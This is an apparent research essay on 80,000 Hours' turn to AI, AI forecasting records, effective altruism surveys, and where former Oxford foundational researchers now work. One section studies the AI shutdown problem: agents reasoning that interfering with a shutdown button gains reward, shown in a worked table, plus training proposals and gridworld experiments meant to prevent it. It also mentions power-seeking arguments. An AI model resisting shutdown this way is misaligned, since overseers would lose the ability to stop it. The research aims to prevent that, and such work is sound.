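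It is hard to say what would make 80,000 Hours reverse course. The organisation set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction and planned to work out what the warning signs would be. It gave two examples of relevant news, about the likely path of AI and about how much good the new strategy was doing, but no figures. When it later revised its date for AGI, which was news about the path of AI, it kept the strategy. Without a specific threshold, critics can't check whether that decision was consistent with the original plan.

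### The new strategy in practice

The shift took place under Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive in January 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. He had been FHI's assistant director, so he knew foundational research at first hand.

The organisation has grown since then. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports 50 staff, with 12 in career services, seven on the podcast, six on the website and four making videos. One video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", has had over three million views. In May 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026) advertised eight more jobs and described staff capacity as one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

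80,000 Hours' headhunters produced 647 "strong new leads" in the last quarter of 2025, meaning people a hiring manager contacted but hadn't previously known about. 80,000 Hours also surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 that gave usable answers about candidates, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. Employers also received more weak applications from it than in 2024. These figures suggest that 80,000 Hours has real influence over who applies for jobs, though they come from its own survey, and about half the organisations gave no usable answer about candidates.

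The new edition of the career guide, by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, was due in bookshops in late May 2026. It is still a general book about having a fulfilling career that helps others, but Todd added two chapters on AI, one on its effects on the job market and one on why it is the most pressing issue facing society.

Todd discussed the advice in a podcast episode, *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*. According to its introduction, some leading AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI beginning to automate AI research during 2026, and 60% by the end of 2028. In Qureshi's summary, Todd deals with this kind of uncertainty by describing three possible periods before AI outperforms people at most tasks, from a couple of years to a few decades, and working out what each would mean for someone planning a career. Todd also explains how to move into work on AI risk within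 months, and argues that people without technical skills can help.

It is less clear how well others have filled the gap. 80,000 Hours pointed people towards two existing organisations, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and saw room for new advisers on biosecurity and nuclear security. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund in May, which spreads donations across global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and draws on several years of the think tank's research comparing causes. The fund offers donors some of the breadth that 80,000 Hours gave up, but it does not give career advice to students interested in public health.

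### How the forecasts turned out

80,000 Hours' hurry made sense only if AI would progress quickly. In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers complained that it repeated the hype of AI company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

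Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that someone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

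| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
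| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%.

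Todd gives two main explanations for the early mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also misread low scores. If a model goes from 2% to 4% on a test, a forecaster might expect another two points each period, which gives 12% four periods later. But if the score keeps doubling, it will be 64% by then.

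Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder account of the same record, concluding that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one serious miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

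Epoch AI's and Todd's accounts are compatible, because they cover forecasts by different people and errors in forecasting a fast trend grow with time. Epoch AI looked only at 2025, whereas the largest errors Todd describes are in forecasts for later dates. Even in Epoch AI's more favourable account, the two clearest errors were underestimates.

Todd had an interest in showing that the March 2025 warning was justified, and chose which forecasts to compare. But Todd also reports several embarrassing misses, and anyone can check the scores. At the least, the record counts against the critics who dismissed the article as hype.

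It supports the prediction of AGI by 2030 less directly, because passing tests and earning revenue are different from being able to do most intellectual work. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and they were right. Events have moved only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. At that pace, three years of developments in the scenario would take about 3.3 to 4.3 years.

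80,000 Hours pushed back its expected date for AGI early in 2026, after a year in which AI scored better than expected on many tests. That revision could still be right, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests and overestimate how soon passing them will let it do most people's jobs.

### Surveys of the movement

The largest survey of people in effective altruism found that they only partly share 80,000 Hours' view of AI. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analysed about 1,850 responses to a question about how many resources each cause should receive, with five possible answers ranging from none to "top priority".

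Respondents rated AI risks about as highly as global health and poverty. Roughly 70% called each a top or near-top priority, and 35% chose "top priority" for AI, compared with 30% for global health, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity. Only the ratings for AI and animal welfare had risen since 2022. So the audience had been moving towards 80,000 Hours' position, but the average respondent did not put AI first "by a considerable margin".

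When asked to divide the movement's resources among broad categories, respondents allocated about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks) and 24% to animals. Highly engaged respondents were closer to 80,000 Hours' view, allocating 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged.

Ratings for research into cause prioritisation rose between 2018 and 2020 and then fell until 2024, a decline that started well before the Oxford institutes closed. This research overlaps a good deal with global priorities research, so the decline is some evidence that ordinary members came to value foundational work less. The evidence is weak, though, because ratings for climate change, mental health and nuclear security followed the same pattern. Pedersen and Moss suggest general causes, including the boom in the movement's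 funding around 2020 and the later collapse of FTX.

Agreement with longtermism fell by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024. One cluster of people agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and another disagreed.

The movement's leaders were less enthusiastic about foundational work than these results might suggest. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for the heads of community-building organisations and others with influence over the movement. It asked them roughly what percentage of the movement's money should go to each area over the next five years. Their average answers were 26.8% for AI, 15.7% for global health, 14.7% for farm animals and 8.2% for biosecurity.

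The share for AI was about the same as in a similar survey of leaders in 2019, while the share for cause prioritisation fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. When the 2024 respondents rated the value of recruiting people with various skills, leadership and strategy scored highest, at 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training lowest, at 3.0.

These answers are the most direct survey evidence that influential people had come to see less value in more foundational research. The fall of 3.9 percentage points is too large to come from one unusual answer, since in a group of 25, one person moving from 10% to 5% would lower the average by only 0.2 points. But a different guest list could explain it, because the organisers of the 2024 meeting chose people with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, who might want managers more than philosophers.

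The low score for philosophical training also reflects whom leaders want to recruit. Philosophers helped to found the movement, so it may already have plenty of them, and leaders could value their work highly but still prefer to hire a manager next.

Rethink Priorities warns against putting too much weight on the results, because respondents had only 30 minutes and some found the questions too difficult. Respondents also disagreed widely, proposing shares for AI that ranged from about 5% to 45%. On average, the leaders leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas, a few months before 80,000 Hours decided to do something close to that. The 2023 respondents had been significantly more favourable, but they were a different group.

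### Debates and votes on the EA Forum

Forum users were still debating foundational questions in the week that 80,000 Hours announced its shift. During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, on 17–23 March 2025, they debated whether additional effort does more good by making human extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which people survive. This is close to the question in GPI's research agenda about extinction and political institutions.

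The user jackva questioned the value of the exercise in *jackva's quick takes*, writing that few practical projects clearly serve one of these aims and not the other, so settling the question would change little, and that debating it in public would alienate potential allies. This criticism of the marginal value of foundational research comes from inside the movement. It is not fully persuasive, because the answer would be of some use to a funder choosing between preventing pandemics and studying how to govern the world after AGI.

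A year later the subject was AI. *AGI & Animals Debate Week* describes how users moved a slider to give their view on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The change of subject could look like the Forum following 80,000 Hours, but the topic also shows how a basic question about whose welfare matters can continue as a question about AI.

The votes in these debates can't show how the movement ranks its causes. In *Propose a debate topic*, an organiser who had run three debate weeks advises choosing statements that are likely to split the Forum. A close result may therefore mean only that the organiser correctly predicted the split.

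The Forum's yearly donation election makes people choose between recipients. *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025) reports that 314 people voted and that the three winners shared about $15,200. Two winners, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Shrimp Welfare Project, help animals, and the third, the Against Malaria Foundation, works in global health.

Voters could have agreed with 80,000 Hours that AI was the most important problem and still sent this money elsewhere. A few thousand dollars would make almost no difference to a field in which Coefficient Giving alone was spending hundreds of millions.

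All these surveys and votes reach people who identify with effective altruism or at least read its forum, and the most committed are probably the most likely to respond. They miss many people in AI safety who have no connection to the movement, and anyone who left because it had become too focused on AI. Both large surveys also predate the shift, so neither shows what 80,000 Hours' audience thought of it.

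## Where foundational researchers and new entrants went

Most of the foundational researchers whose later work is easy to find are still doing foundational research, though nearly all of it is now about AI. Several work at or with Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with nine researchers. A few turned to applied work, and one joined an AI company. Newcomers have far more ways into technical and policy work than into foundational research, because funders pay for large training programmes in those two fields and the Oxford programmes that trained foundational researchers have ended.

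### Three departures from Coefficient Giving

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving in 2025, the year its long-range research team ended. Davidson moved to Forethought and continued to study the speed of AI progress. Forethought's page *Tom Davidson* includes a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, but won't prevent it. Other articles are more practical, such as one from October on hard cases in deciding how AI models should behave.

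Cotra's turn to applied work began before she changed jobs, since she led Coefficient's technical safety programme in 2024. She now assesses the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are.

Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he went to Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its AI models to have. He thought his background suited the work and that it might be the best way for him to help. He was also finishing a series of fairly abstract essays on making advanced AI safe, and wanted to learn what it would take to put such ideas into practice.

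Carlsmith considers an argument that the job matters less than it seems. The argument is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their rules, because it is easy to write a rule against taking over the world and much harder to build an AI that obeys its rules. He has some sympathy with this but still thinks the work is worth trying.

Carlsmith's reasons concern the marginal value of his own next few years. Someone who has spent nearly seven years on big-picture questions may learn more from a year inside an AI company than from another year of writing, but a newcomer's first year on those questions could still be worthwhile. Carlsmith still supports the research. In a testimonial for Forethought's *Donate* page, he calls the organization's field highly neglected and crucially important, and Forethought well worth funding.

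### Former staff of the Oxford institutes

William MacAskill, a co-founder of GPI, was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford before he joined Forethought, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. He was involved in Forethought from its start in mid-2024, about a year before GPI closed, so the closure can't be why he first got involved. Nick Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative became a registered company in August 2023, before the faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's contracts.

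Luca Righetti left Coefficient's prioritisation team before it closed. He joined GovAI, the governance programme that had left FHI in 2021, and started a team there that studies how AI could cause harm, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Two former GPI researchers started a newsletter on AI consciousness and moral status. They introduced it with a review of the year, *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026).

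| Person | Earlier post | Later work | Foundational questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson | Coefficient Giving | Forethought | took them along |
| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient Giving | METR | turned to applied work |
| Joe Carlsmith | Coefficient Giving | Anthropic | applied work, with philosophy on the side |
| Luca Righetti | Coefficient Giving | GovAI | turned to applied work |
| William MacAskill | GPI | Forethought | took them along |
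| Patrick Butlin | GPI | research on AI welfare | took them along, with more experiments |
| Bradford Saad | GPI | newsletter on digital minds | still works on them |
| Lucius Caviola | GPI | newsletter on digital minds | still works on them |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | took them along |
| Toby Ord | FHI | space governance, with Forethought | still works on them |
| Damon Binder | FHI | Coefficient's biosecurity team | mostly applied work |

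The table covers four people from Coefficient and seven former staff of the Oxford institutes whose later work appears on an employer's page or in a publication. This selection favours people who kept working on foundational questions, because a philosopher who writes a newsletter about digital minds is easier to find than one who left research for an ordinary job. The table includes only three of the eight philosophy researchers named in the Global Priorities Institute's *Leadership team* in spring 2025, and only three former staff of FHI, which had about 40 staff at its largest. It therefore shows that some people continued this work after leaving these institutions, but it can't show what proportion stopped.

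The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reports 14 university places for alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics. These alumni evidently continued in academia, though perhaps not on GPI's questions.

### Forethought

Forethought grew out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research but calls itself a new team and project. It began with money from two wealthy donors, whom it did not name even when a reader asked. In November 2026, Forethought's *About us* listed 14 staff, of whom nine were researchers and five worked in management, operations and outreach.

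Forethought said it planned either a basic 2026 budget of $4.1 million, for about 13 full-time staff, or a larger one of $5.1 million, for about 16. Its staff of 14 suggests that it raised at least roughly the smaller amount. The two grants visible in public records total $303,000, less than Forethought's average annual cost of about $317,000 per person, so private gifts must have supplied nearly all the money.

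The smaller budget is about two-thirds of the $6 million a year that FHI and GPI together used to receive from Open Philanthropy. But it pays for fewer researchers than the 15 that GPI alone had in late 2021. Forethought has to pay for its own offices, administration and insurance, and it competes for staff with better-paid jobs in AI.

In late 2025 Forethought's director, Max Dalton, expected to find more people worth hiring than Forethought could afford. He was raising money and so had reason to say this, but he based the claim on a hiring round that was under way and had attracted strong applicants. It is evidence against the idea that foundational research receives little money only because too few people can do it.

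Forethought's *Careers* compares the organisation's style and focus to those of FHI and Coefficient's Worldview Investigations team. Forethought's researchers have written about how a small group could use AI to seize power, whether people can make deals with AI systems that don't share their goals, and who should govern resources in space. They also study whether making the future very good matters more than ensuring that humanity survives. GPI's philosophers would recognise that question and others on Forethought's list, such as how important moral diversity is and whether to leave some decisions to later generations.

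Forethought differs from GPI mainly in requiring all its work to bear on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Researchers may develop their own agendas, including ones that contradict Forethought's earlier work, as long as the work helps society through that transition. A philosopher who wanted to work on discount rates for climate policy would have fitted in at GPI but probably not at Forethought.

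### Smaller homes, and two AI companies

Bostrom's initiative appears to be much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $60,000 for it in 2025, after advancing it $80,000. At Forethought's costs, $80,000 would pay one person for about three months, though Bostrom may well have other donors. He writes on his website that he is mostly thinking about AI.

Eleos AI studies whether AI systems could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. GPI studied this question philosophically, and Eleos is starting to study part of it experimentally. MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, which describes a training placement with Eleos's chief scientist, suggests testing whether models' reported preferences match their choices. It also cites a 2026 paper that Butlin co-wrote on persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits.

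Eleos AI Research wants the same skills that AI companies do. For its *Research Scientist* post, it asks for a record of leading machine learning experiments and offers $201,634 to $428,982 a year. The top of that range is slightly more than Coefficient offered for its senior research post.

Some philosophers work at AI companies. Amanda Askell was already shaping Claude's character at Anthropic when Carlsmith arrived, and Google DeepMind employed the political philosopher Iason Gabriel well before either Oxford institute closed. These jobs are closely tied to products. Carlsmith has to produce a text that Anthropic can use to train a model, so he can't leave a hard question open for ten years, as a professor can.

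Money for research on digital minds may be growing. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Good Ventures now appears open to supporting such work, and that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including how the brain produces conscious experience. That is about $60 million a year, roughly ten times what the two Oxford institutes received from Open Philanthropy, though little of it is likely to go to philosophers.

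### What changes outside a university

Leaving a university makes it easier to publish quickly. Forethought released more than 20 papers in its first year, mostly as reports on its own website. Academic philosophers often wait years for a journal to publish their work, which is a serious drawback for work meant to influence decisions companies are making about AI now.

The drawback is less scrutiny from outsiders. Forethought holds weekly seminars, some with external researchers, and its staff comment on one another's drafts. In a comment on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, a researcher who had recently joined praised the feedback. But friendly colleagues tend to share assumptions that an anonymous journal referee may not.

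Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), posted on his website, shows why those assumptions matter. He asks how soon superintelligence should arrive if we count only people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without an enormous advance in medicine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 40 years left, but would live another 1,000 if superintelligence arrived safely today and would die at once if it went wrong. Going ahead gives a longer expected life as long as the chance of disaster is below 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years averages out to 40 years. Bostrom's models are more elaborate and allow for safety improving while people wait, but they also imply that high risks are often worth accepting.

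Bostrom's 2003 argument favoured caution because it counted everyone who might ever live. Whether future people count is the kind of question GPI studied, and the answer can reverse the advice about AI. Bostrom could publish the paper without waiting for peer review, so policymakers could use it sooner, but they would have to judge for themselves how much weight to give its starting assumption.

Researchers' freedom to publish depends more on the particular employer than on whether it is a university. Forethought has no official views, and its researchers can publish things that their colleagues strongly disagree with. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs approval for writing about his work there but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects social pressure, confidential information and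 lack of time to hinder his writing somewhat. He says he would see serious restrictions as a strong reason to leave.

In the post announcing his move, he wrote that technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in such a disaster. So a company can tolerate a lot of public criticism from a new employee, at least one who was already well known.

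Money is a harder problem for independence. A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that someone who helps evaluate Claude's constitution shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that the model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept shares in Anthropic, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, but to reconsider later.

METR has a stricter policy and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, although it acknowledges using large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Working at a university does not fully protect researchers from donor influence either. FHI and GPI both depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and because FHI's contracts were short, few of its researchers had the job security that lets a tenured professor risk displeasing a donor.

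### Training programmes for newcomers

MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, began as a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants. Coefficient Giving gave the programme its first $250,000 in 2019. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. Coefficient Giving also repeats a figure from MATS that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

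Those admission rates imply roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants for each cohort of 100. The people admitted were already promising and keen to work in the field, and many would have entered it without MATS. The 80% figure therefore shows where alumni work, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of them MATS brought into the field.

Coefficient is now paying for much more recruitment. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to bring talented people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient to cover two years. Kairos started by supporting university groups and is adding events and help for new organisations. It doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. Its $25 million a year is about six times Forethought's basic budget, and Kairos is one of several organisations that recruit for the field.

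Governance research is growing too, though from a small base. GovAI, a policy organisation, is one of the largest groups by staff to come out of FHI. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and it also took on 11 research scholars, who hold training posts. Not counting the scholars, the team is nearly twice as large as Forethought's.

Young academics have lost several ways into foundational research. GPI's summer fellowship and predoctoral programme have ended, and so has FHI's scholars' programme. The present Forethought has also wound down a fellowship for doctoral students. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* (2022) introduces fellows from that programme, including an economist at MIT who worked on long-run growth.

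The nearest replacements are AI safety programmes. MATS's *Forethought* offers fellows mentoring on AI macrostrategy, including power concentration, space governance and acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other). Eleos takes MATS fellows for its research on AI welfare, and Anthropic planned to include some AI welfare work in its fellowship for safety researchers. A student can therefore still get into quite abstract research by joining a technical safety programme.

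None of these programmes supports aspiring academics in the way the Oxford ones did. Someone who started a two-year predoctoral post in 2026 and then did a six-year doctorate would finish in 2034. A funder who expects transformative AI before then might reasonably support people who can contribute sooner. If it arrives later, fewer trained philosophers and economists will be available to work on these questions in the 2030s, and donors will not be able to make up the shortfall quickly.

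### Pay at AI companies

AI companies' pay can attract researchers regardless of what they think of their current work. LawAI (2026), a think tank on law and AI, notes that one AI researcher was reportedly offered 20 times the roughly $10 million budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Offers of about $200 million are extremely rare, and philosophers are unlikely to receive them. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put a typical Anthropic offer to a mid-level engineer or researcher at about $550,000 a year, well above the top of Eleos's pay range.

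High pay can attract people who want to give the money away. An Anthropic employee commented on the same post that the company matches later hires' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their shares. Someone with $1 million in shares who gave away a quarter of them would, with the match, direct $500,000 to charity, enough to employ one person at Forethought for about a year and a half. A researcher could move to Anthropic to fund such work while believing that Forethought's research was more valuable than the new job.

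Competition for staff also makes research more expensive. Berger says that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, and see that work as about as useful as grantmaking. Coefficient was considering raising its own staff's pay and expected to help other AI safety organisations do the same. If salaries and budgets both rose by 30%, the budgets would pay for no more researchers than before, so some of the growth in AI safety grants may be buying the same work at a higher price.

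Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. They may come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and some would be more useful elsewhere. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best company for him to do this particular job. Of the eleven people in the table, only he went to an AI company, so pay probably explains few of the other moves. Companies rarely publish staff lists, so the table misses some moves, and pay may explain more of those.

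## What earlier foundational research produced

Some past foundational research has proved very valuable, but past results are a poor guide to how much more to fund. FHI helped start the field of AI governance before governments took much interest in it. Work in decision theory at GPI led to experiments in training AI agents that do not resist shutdown, though no AI developer appears to have adopted the method. Both institutes also studied tiny probabilities and infinite worlds. That work has interested philosophers but had little visible practical effect.

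### From a chapter on AI to a European code of practice

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival. Sandberg describes how its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller. *Racing to the Precipice*, released in 2013 by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build powerful AI first. If the winner takes everything and safety work slows a team down, each team has a reason to do less of that work.

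The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a research programme on ideas like these. According to GovAI, Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI in 2018 as the successor to smaller groups at Yale and Oxford. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out the field's first research agenda, which covers what AI may become able to do, how firms and governments will compete over it, and what institutions would ideally govern it. Dafoe complained there that scholars were paying the AI revolution negligible attention. Dafoe also thought that AI with the wrong values was a much greater risk if labs and countries raced each other, and cited FHI's *Racing to the Precipice*.

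The centre started small. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an early 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe counted almost a dozen people working on the subject. In *Annual Report 2018*, he still described the field as "in its infancy".

In 2025, four years after leaving Oxford, GovAI spent $11.9 million, nearly twice as much as in 2024. It lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for the year, some of them written mainly by outsiders. One of its directors, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers of the riskiest models can meet their legal obligations. Jade Leung, who was at the launch of FHI's governance programme in 2017, was by November 2025 the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

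Most of GovAI's current work is applied. In one 2025 report, Righetti estimated that the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan attacks. FHI made its foundational contribution much earlier, by identifying the subject and giving researchers somewhere to study it.

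### Decision theory and the off switch

An AI agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, treated this as a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In a 2024 paper, Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even at a cost to themselves.

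Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A small improvement to either outcome breaks that indifference. If an agent is indifferent between running for one hour and running for two, adding a single coin to the two-hour run makes it prefer that run, which gives it a reason to block the shutdown button.

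Thornley's solution is to give the agent gaps in its preferences, which people also seem to have. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician would probably still be torn if the law firm offered another £100 a year. That person doesn't prefer either career but isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent person would choose law for the extra £100.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. Such an agent can prefer three coins to one in a 50-step run, but it has no preference between any 50-step run and any 100-step run.

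Thornley then proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what the paper calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of run is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can pay one coin to interfere with the shutdown button:

| | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
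| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| Interfere | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 |

An ordinary coin-collecting agent would interfere with the button, because it expects 8.2 coins if it interferes and 2.8 if it doesn't. An agent with Neutrality+ ignores the probabilities of a short or long run. Interfering would leave it one coin worse off in either case, so it leaves the button alone.

Researchers have begun to train such agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. By moving onto a button, the agent can make the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues score each agent on two things:

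- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length of game.
- Usefulness measures how well the agent collects coins compared with the best possible result for a game of that length.

The reward function, called DReST, gives less reward for coins when the agent keeps choosing the same game length. The agent therefore gets the most reward by varying the length and playing well each time.

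In an earlier version of these experiments, Thornley and four co-authors found that simple agents learned to do both. Cullen and colleagues have extended the approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

These results show that the proposal can work in a small game, but they are far from showing that it would work in a commercial AI agent. Neutrality also removes only one motive for resisting shutdown, the preference for running longer. An agent could still do harm before anyone switched it off, or disable the shutdown button by accident while doing something else.

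Even so, this is a clear case of philosophy producing something engineers can test. An engineer who assumed that preferences are complete would have had little reason to look for this solution. It also took far less time than AI governance did, since Thornley's theoretical papers and the first experiments came out within about a year of each other.

### Tiny chances and infinite worlds

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than the certainty of a modest one. It sounds absurd but is hard to avoid. Most people with a guaranteed benefit would agree to make it ten times larger in return for multiplying their chance of getting it by 0.99. If each such trade is an improvement, then 1,000 in a row must be an improvement too, but they would leave only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything.

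Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas developed an argument of this kind into a paradox, published in the journal *Noûs* in 2024. To avoid the conclusion, one must either reject one of the trades, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, and both options are unattractive.

Infinite ethics has a similar difficulty. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people, adding a billion more leaves the total infinite. A theory that ranks outcomes by total happiness then gives no reason to prefer a rescue to a massacre. Bostrom pioneered work on the problem at FHI, and GPI's philosophers and economists spent years looking for theories that avoid it.

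The Global Priorities Institute's publication list includes about ten papers with fanaticism, tiny probabilities or infinity in the title, several of them in leading journals. That is success by Greaves's standard of academic respectability. But no published grant decision, law or safety practice seems to be based on any of these papers.

The best argument for foundational research is that funders already rely on answers to its questions. Coefficient Giving did so when it took up AI safety as a long shot with enormous stakes. Funders need to know whether that kind of reasoning is sound before they spend billions.

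Suppose a hypothetical funder gives $1 billion a year, and a research project has a 1% chance of moving 5% of that money to uses twice as good. The project would be worth about $500,000 in its first year (0.01 × $50 million), enough to pay several philosophers. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be worth only $5,000, and we can't tell from the record which figure to use.

The question has also become less relevant to AI. A funder who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster, and that grants can lower it noticeably, doesn't need fanaticism to justify those grants. The question still matters when choosing between that work and something with a tiny chance of an even larger effect.

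### What the sceptics dispute

David Thorstad, another philosopher who worked at GPI, disputes the calculations that make reducing extinction risk look so valuable. Bostrom's argument for caution relies on a very long future. In a 2023 paper, Thorstad pointed out that it is hard to expect such a future while also believing that the risk of extinction is high.

Suppose every century brings the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk completely raises that to five, a gain of one century. If *r* is 1%, the value rises from 99 centuries to 100, again a gain of one. In this model, reducing this century's risk can never be worth more than one century of civilisation.

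The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century could secure a very long future, and Bostrom's conclusion would still hold. So the disagreement is largely about whether the risk will fall far enough and stay low.

Other sceptics question the case for expecting dangerous AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a formal argument by Turner and colleagues that AI agents will tend to seek power, and raises three challenges to it:

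- The argument concerns agents that avoid shutdown, which is not the same as agents that pursue their goals to a catastrophic extent.
- Feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.
- The mathematics covers what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values. That reveals little about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave.

If POST training works on advanced agents, it might be a technical solution of just the kind the second challenge needs.

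If these criticisms are right and the risks from AI are small, founding the field of AI governance did less good than its admirers think. But Thorstad's criticism is also foundational research, and GPI paid for some of it. A funder who finds it persuasive has a reason to spend less on preventing extinction, and an example of foundational work that could redirect a lot of money.

### What Sandberg would tell a successor

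Sandberg thinks FHI succeeded because it wrote about subjects before they were fashionable and stayed with them for years. That requires stability, so he values long-term funding with few restrictions more than large sums. FHI's early output supports his view on restrictions. The institute produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, but he concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done to satisfy grants rather than to answer the questions FHI cared about.

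He also credits a mixture of disciplines, tolerance for eccentrics and very few planning meetings. The best administrators joined research discussions and sometimes helped write papers. He would tell a successor to keep asking which topics are important enough to aim at, and to avoid FHI's mistakes in dealing with its host and organising itself as it grew.

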